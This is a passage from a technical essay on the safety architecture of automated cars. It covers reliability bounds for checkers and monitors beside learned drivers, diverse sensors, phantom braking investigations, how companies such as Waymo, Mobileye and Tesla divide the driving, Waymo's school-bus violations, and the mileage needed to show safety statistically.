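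The bound therefore requires a different number from the one in the car example. A checker that misses 1 unsafe proposal in 1,000 is certainly imperfect, so its p_B is 1 and the bound is no lower than it would be without the checker. A checker with a p_B of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9 per cent chance of never missing anything. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that it is flawed, in which case every car running that software has the same flaw and the fleet might let through unsafe proposals at the full 10⁻⁴ an hour. The average is still 10⁻⁷ an hour, but the operator would see either no failures of this kind or many.

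Assessors must also estimate p_A and p_B, and the two estimates may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust the simple channel less. Suppose an assessor considers it equally likely that the developers were careful, with p_A = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and p_B = 2 × 10⁻⁴, or careless, with both values nine times higher. The averages are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but the average of the product is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, higher than the 10⁻⁷ obtained by multiplying the averages. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to this problem, which the bound does not solve, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

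Littlewood and Rushby account for the link by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, which makes the bound approximately C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, in line with the limits that British assessors place on claims about any system. If p_A and p_B are both 10⁻³, their product is 10⁻⁶, a tenth of C, so the bound depends mostly on the assessors' doubts about common faults.

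Their formula for a monitor that supervises a continuously operating system fits a car better:

failure rate ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B

F_A is the rate at which the main system becomes unsafe, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M₁ is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as sensors. In the car example, M₁ is 5 × 10⁻⁶. Littlewood and Rushby expect that suitable design can make M₁ small, which is plausible for an aircraft's fuel sensors. Making M₁ small is much harder for a car whose driver and checker read the same object list, because M₁ then includes every dangerous error in that list.

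A short program that implements the RSS formula could well be perfect in this sense, but its input could not. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the properties a monitor tests are models of the outside world, which fit some situations better than others. Engineers can measure how reliable such a model is, but they cannot claim that it is perfect. In a car, they can make a strong claim that the program applies the safe-gap rule correctly, but only a statistical claim that the car is right when it reports an empty lane.

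A shared misjudgement can also block warnings from a monitor that has its own information. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps could not send its commands, but the system had rated it the healthier of the two fuel computers. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. A car's checker would have the same weakness if it could brake only after the main perception system had confirmed the obstacle.

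### Sensors that fail for different reasons

The most direct way to reduce M₁ is to give the checker its own sensors. Littlewood and Rushby note that nuclear protection systems commonly base their channels on different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. In a car, low sun can blind a camera but hardly affects radar, and fog shortens the range of a lidar. According to Bansal and colleagues, distance errors grow in proportion to distance for lidar but with the square of the distance for a pair of cameras.

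A second sensor helps more when it performs poorly in different scenes from the first. In the earlier illustration, the same 1 per cent of scenes was hard for both channels. Suppose instead that one channel uses a camera and performs poorly in glare, while the other uses lidar and performs poorly in fog. Each condition occurs in 1 per cent of scenes, and the two never occur together. The miss rates stay the same.

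| Scenes that are hard for the two channels | Obstacles that both miss |
|---|---|
| the same scenes | 81 in a million |
| unrelated scenes | 1 in a million |
| always different scenes | 0.2 in a million |

Well-chosen sensors can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is harder to achieve in practice, because heavy rain or spray can impair a camera and a lidar at once.

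The benefit disappears if software merges the sensor data into a single object list before the driver and the checker read it. The checker needs its own path from the sensor to the braking decision. Even then, the channels may share a power supply, a clock and an estimate of the car's position. Bloomfield and colleagues support using diverse components but warn that each addition makes the system more complex and gives attackers more to exploit.

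### Detecting occupied space

A checker needs much less information than a driver. To avoid a collision, it has to detect which parts of the road are occupied, but it doesn't have to identify what occupies them. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that whether a path avoids every obstacle depends only on the combined region the obstacles occupy. An obstacle's height matters only if the car might pass underneath.

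Perception Simplex therefore adds a safety layer that detects obstacles in lidar data using geometry instead of a neural network. The line between the points where two neighbouring laser beams land is nearly flat on level ground and steep on an obstacle. The algorithm, Depth Clustering, uses this angle to separate obstacles from the ground. It takes 40 milliseconds on one processor core of a small computer.

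Because the algorithm is geometric, Bansal and colleagues can calculate what it is able to detect. It always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + c

where k and c depend on the lidar. Low obstacles therefore have to be closer. If D is the distance within which the car has to stop, b its braking rate and L the delay before it brakes, the highest safe speed is

v = √((bL)² + 2bD) − bL

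The limit is 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) for a simulated obstacle 0.75 metres high, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. The stopping distance at that speed is only 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres. The delay is optimistic because it includes computation but not the response of the brakes. With the half-second delay used in earlier examples, the limit would be about 52 km/h.

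While the car is driving, the safety layer compares its own detections with the object list from the neural network. If the list lacks an obstacle that the car could hit within the time it needs to stop, the safety layer brakes. Otherwise the main driving software, Apollo, stays in control.

Bansal and colleagues tested this by deleting a vehicle in the car's path from the network's list. They varied the starting speed from 5 to 40 m/s and the distance from 10 to 100 metres. At starting speeds below the calculated limit, the safety layer's results were identical to those of a car that braked from the first moment, which is the best any safety layer could do. Above the limit, the safety layer had more collisions than the car that braked immediately.

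The researchers also ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes that Waymo had recorded on real roads. In these scenes, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no missed obstacles. In 153 cases, the label was larger than the obstacle or in the wrong place, and in the other 10, the algorithm had split one vehicle into several pieces.

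This is a good result, but even 7,565 independent trials without a miss would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the algorithm misses fewer than about 1 in 2,500. The evidence here is weaker because the same vehicle appears in many consecutive frames, so the trials were not independent. For example, all 10 split detections were of one vehicle.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps out in front of the car. Obstacles must also meet a minimum height. With Waymo's lidar, the algorithm can always detect obstacles half a metre high out to 75 metres, but a person lying in the road may be lower than that, in which case detection is guaranteed only at shorter distances. The calculation also excludes the parts of the algorithm that suppress false detections, so it does not show how much needless braking could occur.

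### Unfamiliar scenes and uncertain measurements

A neural network produces an answer for every image, including one unlike anything in its training data. A monitor for unfamiliar input is designed to detect such images. It may store the values that training images produce inside the network and measure how far a new image's values lie from them. Another method is to train several networks separately and treat strong disagreement between them as a warning, such as when one labels a dark shape a dog, another a bag and a third a shadow.

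A monitor of this kind can produce far more false warnings than real ones. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95 per cent of those but also 1 per cent of ordinary images. Out of 10,000 images, it will flag about 100 ordinary ones and at most one unfamiliar one. At ten images a second, it would give a false warning about every ten seconds. An emergency stop each time would be intolerable, but the car could slow down instead. Slowing from 50 to 36 km/h would shorten the stopping distance in the earlier example from 21 to 12 metres.

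The monitor would probably not help the pedestrian missing from the list. If she is wearing dark clothes on a dark road, the image may closely resemble thousands of training images of empty roads. Networks trained on the same data may all miss her, and so agree with each other. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend monitoring the surroundings as well as the vehicle, so that safety depends less on any one learned component.

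When perception does detect an object, engineers can widen the safety margin to match the uncertainty of the measurement. In the RSS example, a car following another at 20 m/s needs a gap of 22 metres. Suppose the measured gap is 25 metres, with a standard deviation, or typical error, of 1 metre. Subtracting three standard deviations leaves 22 metres, which is just enough. If fog doubles the uncertainty, the same calculation leaves 19 metres, and the car has to drop back to a measured gap of 28 metres.

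The margin protects the car only if the stated uncertainty is right. If errors follow a normal distribution, the measured gap will exceed the true gap by more than three standard deviations about once in 740 measurements. But if the perception system reports a standard deviation of 1 metre when the true value is 2 metres, the three-metre margin covers only one and a half standard deviations. The measured gap will then exceed the true gap by more than the margin about once in 15 measurements, which is about fifty times as often.

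*Perception Simplex* shows that an adequate margin for distance error can require only a small reduction in speed. Its test on recorded data accepted detections that placed an obstacle too far away by up to 10 centimetres plus 5 per cent of the distance. At 21 metres that is about 1.15 metres, but the simulation allowed a margin of only 0.1 metres. Using the larger figure would lower the speed limit from 64 to 62 km/h.

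A perception system outputs no standard deviation for an object it has not detected. Engineers can account for missed objects by making the checker treat every part of the road as occupied until a sensor measures it as free. However, a weak lidar return from wet asphalt would then count as a possible obstacle, and the car might brake unnecessarily.

### Needless braking

A checker that tests the scene ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 1 check in 100,000 wrongly reports a danger, the car makes an unnecessary intervention about every 2.8 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 3,600 unnecessary interventions a day.

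Engineers can require a danger to appear in three checks in a row before the car brakes. This removes most random errors but delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. It helps much less with a shadow or reflection that stays in view for a second, because the same shadow or reflection can cause an error in each check.

False alarms are also harder to reduce by adding a second channel. An unsafe manoeuvre gets through only if the learned driver and the checker both fail, but the checker can cause needless braking by itself. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set a stricter standard for false alarms. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the checker is imperfect may be acceptable for missed dangers, but where false alarms have serious consequences, that chance may need to be 1 in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect checker would rarely raise them.

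In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft stalled and really did roll that fast, the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had not allowed for a stall that caused such a fast roll.

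Needless braking has led to official investigations of several manufacturers. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla in February 2022 after drivers complained of "phantom braking". NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) reports 354 complaints and estimates that 416,000 cars were involved. The closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), raises these figures to 25,900 reports, most of them from Tesla's own records, and 695,000 cars.

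Drivers typically reported that the car slowed by 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead. Many incidents happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. The problem occurred only while cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance features was on, and it was separate from automatic emergency braking. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

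NHTSA found that some of the data were consistent with a link to Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Such a link is plausible, since a shadow can look like an obstacle to a camera but returns no radar echo. However, complaints also rose with news coverage and a recall, so they are a poor measure of how often cars braked. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

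NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that it had not concluded that the cars were free of safety defects. Its conclusion about the hazard applies to cars with an attentive person at the wheel. A driverless car has nobody to press the accelerator, so its software would have to recognise the false alarm itself.

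Stronger braking is more dangerous. Carrier Management (2024) reported in April that NHTSA had upgraded an investigation of automatic emergency braking in about 3 million Hondas to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. The regulator had reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. According to NHTSA's documents for the case, Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the fault or had called it normal.

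In July 2026, American Honda's *Product Update* attributed unexpected deceleration in some of these cars to "software programming issues" and told dealers to install new software. The update covers Accords from model years 2018 to 2020 and CR-Vs from 2017 to 2019. It does not mention the investigation, which covers both models up to 2022. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* describes a separate case involving about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reports and three crashes.

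Lorries have had similar problems. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking magazine, reports that an investigation of Freightliner lorries, opened in May 2023 after 18 complaints, remains active. In some cases, the lorry stopped completely in its lane with nothing in front of it. The article also reports that NHTSA has postponed its stricter requirements for automatic emergency braking in new cars by two years, to September 2031 for large manufacturers, because the technology has "not progressed as much as expected".

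## How deployed systems divide the work

Companies that deploy automated cars describe their designs in safety reports, blog posts, talks and recall filings. These are much less detailed than research papers, and outsiders can rarely check them, but they give some idea of how each product divides the driving: what proposes the path, what can veto it, whether the veto is learned or rule-based and has its own sensors, what drives the car after a veto, and whether a person is responsible.

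### A classical stack beside the learned one

The Mercedes-Benz CLA has two driving "stacks" from NVIDIA, each a complete set of software from perception to control. An end-to-end model does what NVIDIA calls "core driving", and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. In its safety report, NVIDIA presents unified models as a way to handle varied scenes without a complicated chain of modules, but it also advises developers to add guardrails and good uncertainty estimates to generative AI. This may explain why it keeps both stacks.

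In his January 2026 keynote at the CES trade show, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained how control passes between the two stacks. A "policy and safety evaluator" assesses whether the learned model can drive safely in the current situation. If the evaluator is confident that it can, the model drives. Otherwise, the car goes back to the classical stack.

This resembles Simplex with a different switching condition. A Simplex decision module calculates whether the fallback controller could still bring the machine to safety, whereas the evaluator, as Huang described it, estimates whether the learned driver can handle the situation. The car could therefore switch to the classical stack well before any danger arises, and continue its trip because that stack can drive by itself. But the estimate may be wrong in the cases that matter most, because a model that has missed a pedestrian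 may still have high confidence.

NVIDIA's announcement does not mention the evaluator, and Huang did not say whether it is a neural network or a set of rules. The company says its DRIVE Hyperion hardware supplies redundant and diverse sensors, but that does not establish whether the classical stack has its own path from the sensors to the brakes or reads the same object list as the learned model.

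The CLA launched as a Level 2 car, so the driver is responsible throughout. The launch is therefore a limited test of the architecture, because an attentive driver can correct mistakes that get past both stacks. To judge the classical stack, engineers would need to know how often it took over and what the driver had to do afterwards.

### Waymo's "AI-based" backstop

Waymo's cars have no driver, so its software has to catch its own mistakes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models. Waymo rejects a pure end-to-end design because engineers find it hard to understand how such a system makes decisions. It has therefore added an "independent onboard validation layer", which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The layer acts as a "hard backstop"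 if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

So far, this matches the idea of a checker, but Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says that it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The layer might still apply explicit rules to information from neural networks, such as whether a traffic light is red. Engineers could then prove that it applies the rules correctly whenever that information is correct. Alternatively, a trained model might judge whether a path is acceptable. The evidence that the checker works would then be statistical, as it is for the driver, and two models trained on the same recordings could fail in the same scenes.

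Waymo has good reason to use learning somewhere in this layer, because a formula can compare a gap with a stopping distance but cannot recognise a school bus's stop arm or interpret a police officer's hand signals. A checker without learning would have to ignore much of traffic law or get its facts from a component that uses learning.

Waymo combines cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, but does not say whether its "independent" validation layer has its own sensors, computer or training data. It also does not say what drives the car after a veto. A separate model, the Waymo Critic, searches road and simulation data for poor driving so that engineers can improve the software. Waymo does not describe it as vetoing paths while the car is moving.

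### Separate channels at Mobileye

Mobileye, which developed RSS, deals with bad decisions and bad perception separately. RSS uses the safe-distance formula and related rules to limit the manoeuvres that Mobileye's planner may choose. These rules are explicit, but they depend on perception for the gaps and speeds.

For its driverless system, Mobileye has developed two perception channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each is meant to build a complete model of the surroundings on its own. The company calls this "True Redundancy" to distinguish it from the usual practice of merging all the sensor data first. Its driver-assistance products rely mainly on cameras and a supervising human, so they do not have the same protection.

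When two channels disagree, the car needs a rule for choosing between them. In a 2024 description of its safety architecture, Mobileye proposes a primary, a guardian and a fallback component. The primary produces a result, such as the position of the lane. The guardian checks that result, and the car uses the fallback's result if the check fails.

The final result is wrong only if at least two of the three components make a mistake. This can happen in three ways: the guardian accepts a wrong primary result, it rightly rejects the primary result but the fallback is also wrong, or it rejects a correct primary result and the fallback is wrong. If each component errs once in 1,000 cases and the errors are independent, each combination has a probability of about one in a million. The total is about three in a million, the same as for a majority vote among three components. But a vote can fail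 to produce a majority, for example when three programs draw a lane in three slightly different places. The guardian avoids this problem because it only has to judge a result.

The calculation assumes that the two channels fail independently, which may not hold in heavy rain. Mobileye's design addresses shared perception errors more directly than the others in this comparison, but the company has not published how often its two channels miss the same obstacle.

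### Fixed constraints at Aurora and Baidu

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, calls its method "Verifiable AI". Drew Bagnell, its chief scientist, has described a "proposer-ranker" design in which one part of the software generates many possible manoeuvres and another ranks them. Both parts use machine learning. Engineers add explicit requirements, called "invariants", such as stopping at a red light, so that the ranker does not have to learn them from examples.

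Aurora's planner applies its invariants while choosing a path, whereas a checker tests the path after the learned driver has chosen it. If one proposal breaks a rule, the planner can choose another without an emergency stop, much as *Mosaic*'s two planners did. The weakness is that the invariants and the ranking depend on the same perception. Aurora's fault-management system can stop the lorry at the roadside, but it deals with malfunctions, and perception may still be wrong when every component is working.

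Unlike the others, Baidu, the Chinese company behind Apollo, has published the source code of a rule-based safety module, called Guardian. Guardian reads messages from a program that monitors the car's hardware and software. If the monitor reports a serious fault, or if its messages stop for 2.5 seconds, Guardian can replace the normal commands. It then closes the throttle, sets the steering straight ahead and applies the brakes at a fixed strength, with harder braking if the monitor has requested an emergency stop.

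This logic is simple, and its limits are easy to see. On a bend, steering straight could take the car out of its lane. Guardian also does not check the proposed path. Li and colleagues found that Apollo sometimes merged into the side of another vehicle. The software was working but made a bad decision, and Guardian does not monitor for such errors. The public code is a development platform, so it does not show how Baidu's own robotaxi service, Apollo Go, divides the work.

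### Tesla, Wayve and the case for one learned model

Tesla relies mainly on a single network that turns camera images, navigation data and data on the car's motion into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, defended this choice in an October 2025 talk. One of his examples was a large puddle that covers the car's lane. Entering the oncoming lane is usually dangerous, but if the road ahead is visibly clear, driving around the puddle may be better. He argued that engineers cannot write down all such trade-offs, but a network can learn them from human driving.

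He also objected to the boundary between perception and planning. An object list can show that geese are on the road, but it may not show whether they are crossing or have settled there. A driver would wait for geese that are crossing but might go around geese that have settled. In an end-to-end model, the part that chooses the path can use cues about what the geese are doing, even if nobody has defined a category for those cues.

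This is a strong argument for letting a learned model propose the path, but a weaker one against checking that path. A checker could allow the car into the oncoming lane only if the visible clear stretch is long enough for it to return safely. This check would not depend on why the car was crossing. A blanket ban on crossing the centre line would be harmful, so the checker needs a more precise rule such as this one.

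Elluswamy described no independent component that could veto the network's path. In cars with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 feature, the main safeguard is the driver, whose attention a cabin camera monitors. Automatic emergency braking is a separate feature. Tesla's robotaxi service in Texas began in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and the company has since operated some rides without one. What happens when the network is wrong matters much more to passengers on those rides, and Tesla has published little about it.

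Wayve, a British company, also trains one model to drive without detailed maps, and wants to use it in many makes of car. It argues that a model that has learned to drive in one city may need only a little more data to drive in the next. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software in its ProPILOT driver-assistance system from its 2027 financial year. It will combine the software with its own lidar-based perception technology, which it presents as a way to improve collision avoidance. The lidar could provide a check from a different kind of sensor, but Nissan has not explained which component takes priority if the two conflict.

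### A traffic law tested on school buses

Waymo's encounters with school buses offer a rare chance to see how one of these systems follows a simple law. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. A checker could reject any path that passes the bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. The checker would have to recognise the bus and its signals, but not predict what anyone will do.

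In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this law in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the violations to a conflict between waiting for the bus and keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, a category that includes school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars waiting for a bus then calculated that they were obstructing it or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

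The features for priority vehicles had been in earlier software without causing this behaviour. A change in prediction altered a decision elsewhere in the software. The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 8 km/h for a bus and then passed it. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

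By the time of the recall report, Waymo had linked 12 police citations to the fault, all from a period of about seven weeks. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying in January that the cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that meant 2,000 a week, or 14,000 in seven weeks, about one encounter in 1,200 led to a citation. The true failure rate was probably higher, because many violations go unrecorded and some encounters may not have required the car to stop.

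Waymo described the validation layer in August 2026 but did not say when it entered service, so it is unclear whether the layer was running during the first violations. If it was already running in 2025, it did not include this law, misread the signals or allowed an exception for priority vehicles. If Waymo added it later, the first violations are not evidence of how well it works. In either case, the recall shows that a system can contain the right rule and still break it because another rule has priority.

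### Violations after the fix

The problem continued after the fix. Waymo received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin on 1 December, two weeks after it had finished installing the fix, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The count had reached 24 by mid-January.

Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recall report does not explain all the violations. In many of the videos, the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, so it cannot have stopped for the bus and then driven on. He adds that a bus loading children is not about to move, so the car had no need to get out of its way. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release would also need another explanation.

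Difficulty recognising the buses' signals may have been part of the problem. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo collected data on Austin's school buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise and respond to those signals. Waymo told The Independent that this work covered "various light patterns and conditions". Koopman suspects that a larger cause was a change to end-to-end learning that made unusual cases harder to correct, but he presents this as speculation, and Waymo has not confirmed it.

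A violation on 12 January 2026 had yet another immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote agent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth human driver went by before an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, and the driver behind followed.

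The car behaved better than the surrounding drivers until a person gave it the wrong information. Its question suggests that it had not identified the signals with confidence, so asking was reasonable. The design flaw was letting the car proceed on one wrong answer. A stricter system could have required the answer to match the car's own images, or a second person to confirm it. Either check would have made the car wait longer, and the San Francisco power failure showed that such waits can quickly block streets. Even so, the system should require more evidence for a "no" than for a "yes", because a false "no" can send a car past children, while a false "yes" delays it by a few minutes.

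Regulators treat remote help as part of the system. NHTSA's December 2025 request for information included related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to automated driving.

### Whether the cars did worse than people

Waymo has responded to criticism partly by citing its overall safety record. That record does not show whether its cars obey the school-bus law as well as people do.

Koopman attempts to compare Waymo directly with human drivers in Austin. Waymo had about 200 cars there and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations in all, and Koopman puts the human rate at roughly 1 for every 100 cars, which would make Waymo's rate about twelve times as high.

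But a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles (3.2 million kilometres) a week, or about 1,050 kilometres for each of the 3,067 recalled vehicles. A typical American car covers around 400 kilometres a week, so the difference per kilometre would be four or five times instead of twelve. This estimate is still rough because nobody has published how many stopped buses either group met.

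Koopman's second comparison is more damaging. About 98 per cent of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive another. The Texas Tribune reports that Assistant Chief Pickford of the district's police said "the Waymos were not learning". In principle, a fleet should learn faster than people because one update can correct every car at once, but engineers must first find the cause of the violations.

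The behaviour covered by the recall caused no collisions. According to the recall report, the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians also kept working while the cars passed the buses. This gives some protection, but how much depends on speed. With a delay of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², a car at 8 km/h stops in 1.5 metres. At 56 km/h, the speed limit on the road where the January violation happened, it needs 25 metres, and a child can step out from behind a bus much closer than that.

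A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January illustrates the limit, though it apparently involved no school bus. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school. Waymo says its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 27 to under 10 km/h before hitting her, according to Blad. She had minor injuries. Waymo estimates, using its own model, that an attentive human would have hit her at about 23 km/h. The braking may well have spared her a worse injury but did not prevent the collision. The school-bus law makes drivers stop before any child appears, so emergency braking is a poor substitute for it.

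### Keeping the car away from what it gets wrong

Koopman proposes removing stopped school buses from the operational design domain until Waymo can show that its cars handle them. Waymo could keep its cars away from known stops at the scheduled times, treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, or use safety drivers in cars operating near school buses. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to take the simpler step of suspending service while children were boarding and leaving buses, but Waymo refused.

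Waymo responded differently to a later fault, which led its cars to enter freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that the company kept the cars off freeways until it could install new software. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

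Freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map. School buses move, but their stops and timetables are also known in advance, and Koopman notes that Austin's school district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo therefore could have suspended service for a few hours a day, and its refusal to do so was a judgement about acceptable risk and inconvenience.

Another recall shows that recognising a danger is not always enough. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that, on faster roads, Waymo's cars could detect standing water and slow down without stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's software. A "hard backstop" would have needed a rule for when water is too deep to enter and a way to estimate the depth.

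### Where the school-bus investigation stands

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the 2025 fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

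NHTSA refers to "a large number" of incidents, but the total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency's query, which has replaced its earlier investigation, is not a finding that the fix failed. The NTSB is investigating separately, and its preliminary report in March did not determine a probable cause.

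Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If its cars now obey the law reliably, that is the most important fact in the case. But the lack of citations is limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation usually requires a bus with a camera and police who follow up on the recording. Waymo has not published how many stopped buses its cars have met since March, how many they passed, or which later changes made the difference.

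### What the companies leave out

The table summarises the developers' own accounts. "Not disclosed" means that the company has given no clear public answer.

| System | Proposes the path | Can veto or limit it | Type of veto | Own sensors for the veto | After a veto | Human responsible while driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA in the Mercedes-Benz CLA | end-to-end model | evaluator and classical stack | evaluator not disclosed; stack classical | not disclosed | classical stack | yes, Level 2 |
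| Waymo | large learned models | validation layer | "AI-based", with fixed limits | not disclosed | not disclosed | no, Level 4 |
| Mobileye's driverless system | planner | RSS; guardian for perception results | explicit rules for RSS | separate perception channels | RSS response or fallback result | no, when driverless |
| Aurora | learned proposer and ranker | invariants | explicit rules | not disclosed | another proposal; roadside stop after a fault | no, when driverless |
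| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | end-to-end model | driver; separate emergency braking | mainly human | not disclosed | driver | yes, Level 2 |
| Wayve with Nissan (planned) | end-to-end model | not disclosed | not disclosed | Nissan adds lidar; its role in a veto is not disclosed | driver | yes, driver assistance |
| Baidu's open-source Apollo | conventional planner with learned perception | Guardian, after system faults | explicit rules | no separate path check | fixed braking command | depends on the vehicle |

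None of these developers publishes how often its checker intervenes. A useful disclosure would include, as Pek's study of drives around Munich does, the number of checks, the number that failed, and a judgement of how many failures were justified. Without that judgement, a low intervention rate could mean that the learned driver rarely makes mistakes or that the checker misses them, and a high rate could come from a poor driver or an overcautious checker.

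The companies also do not report how often the learned driver and the checker are wrong at the same time. They could estimate this by testing both on labelled recordings, but would have to repeat the tests after each major update.

Regulators ask for some of this information, but the public may not see the answers. After the Santa Monica crash, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the software's decisions, list relevant design changes and give the measures it uses to assess safety. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers, apparently because they are confidential.

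## What proof, testing and road records can show

No company publishes how often its checker intervenes, so outsiders have to judge automated cars by proofs about their rules, tests in simulation or on a track, and the miles they have driven on public roads.

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. The theorem about the provable planner, for example, holds for any number of vehicles, provided that perception is correct and every driver follows the rules. But a proof doesn't give a crash rate. To estimate one, engineers have to measure how often the assumptions fail on the road and how often those failures cause crashes. If perception gives the planner a dangerously wrong description once in 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those errors causes a crash, the errors will cause an average of one crash per million hours, even though the proof is correct.

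Tests show how one version of the software behaved in particular scenes, and they can reveal faults that would rarely appear in ordinary driving. Suppose a situation arises once in a million miles and the car mishandles it one time in 1,000. On the road, the failure would occur about once in a billion miles. A simulator that runs 10,000 variations of the situation would produce the failure about ten times.

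Engineers can turn test results into a crash rate only if they know how common each situation is, and they can't include situations that nobody has thought of or recorded. The simulator also has to be realistic. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot for removing space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, but tests on physical hardware exposed its limitations.

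Road miles require no model of traffic and include situations that nobody anticipated. Their weakness is that the worst crashes are rare.

### The rule of three

If a car has the same small chance λ of a fatal crash in every mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−λn). When λn = 3, this is about 5 per cent, so a car with a fatal-crash rate of 3/n or more has at most a 5 per cent chance of completing n miles without a fatal crash. This is the rule of three: if no event occurs in n miles, the upper bound on its rate is 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence.

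*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US road-death rate at 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022, and between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. To show that its death rate is no higher than the 2022 rate, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.34 × 10⁻⁸), or about 224 million miles (360 million kilometres), without a death. At a rate of 1.1, the distance is 273 million miles. A single death during the test changes the 3 to 4.74 and raises the 224 million miles to about 354 million.

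Kalra and Paddock made this argument for cars in their RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the 2013 death rate, they calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need about 12.5 years to reach the required distance. They also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate that it was 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

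| Event | Human rate in 2013, per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Road testing can therefore show a lot about ordinary crashes and injuries, but it can show very little about deaths until a car is in wide use.

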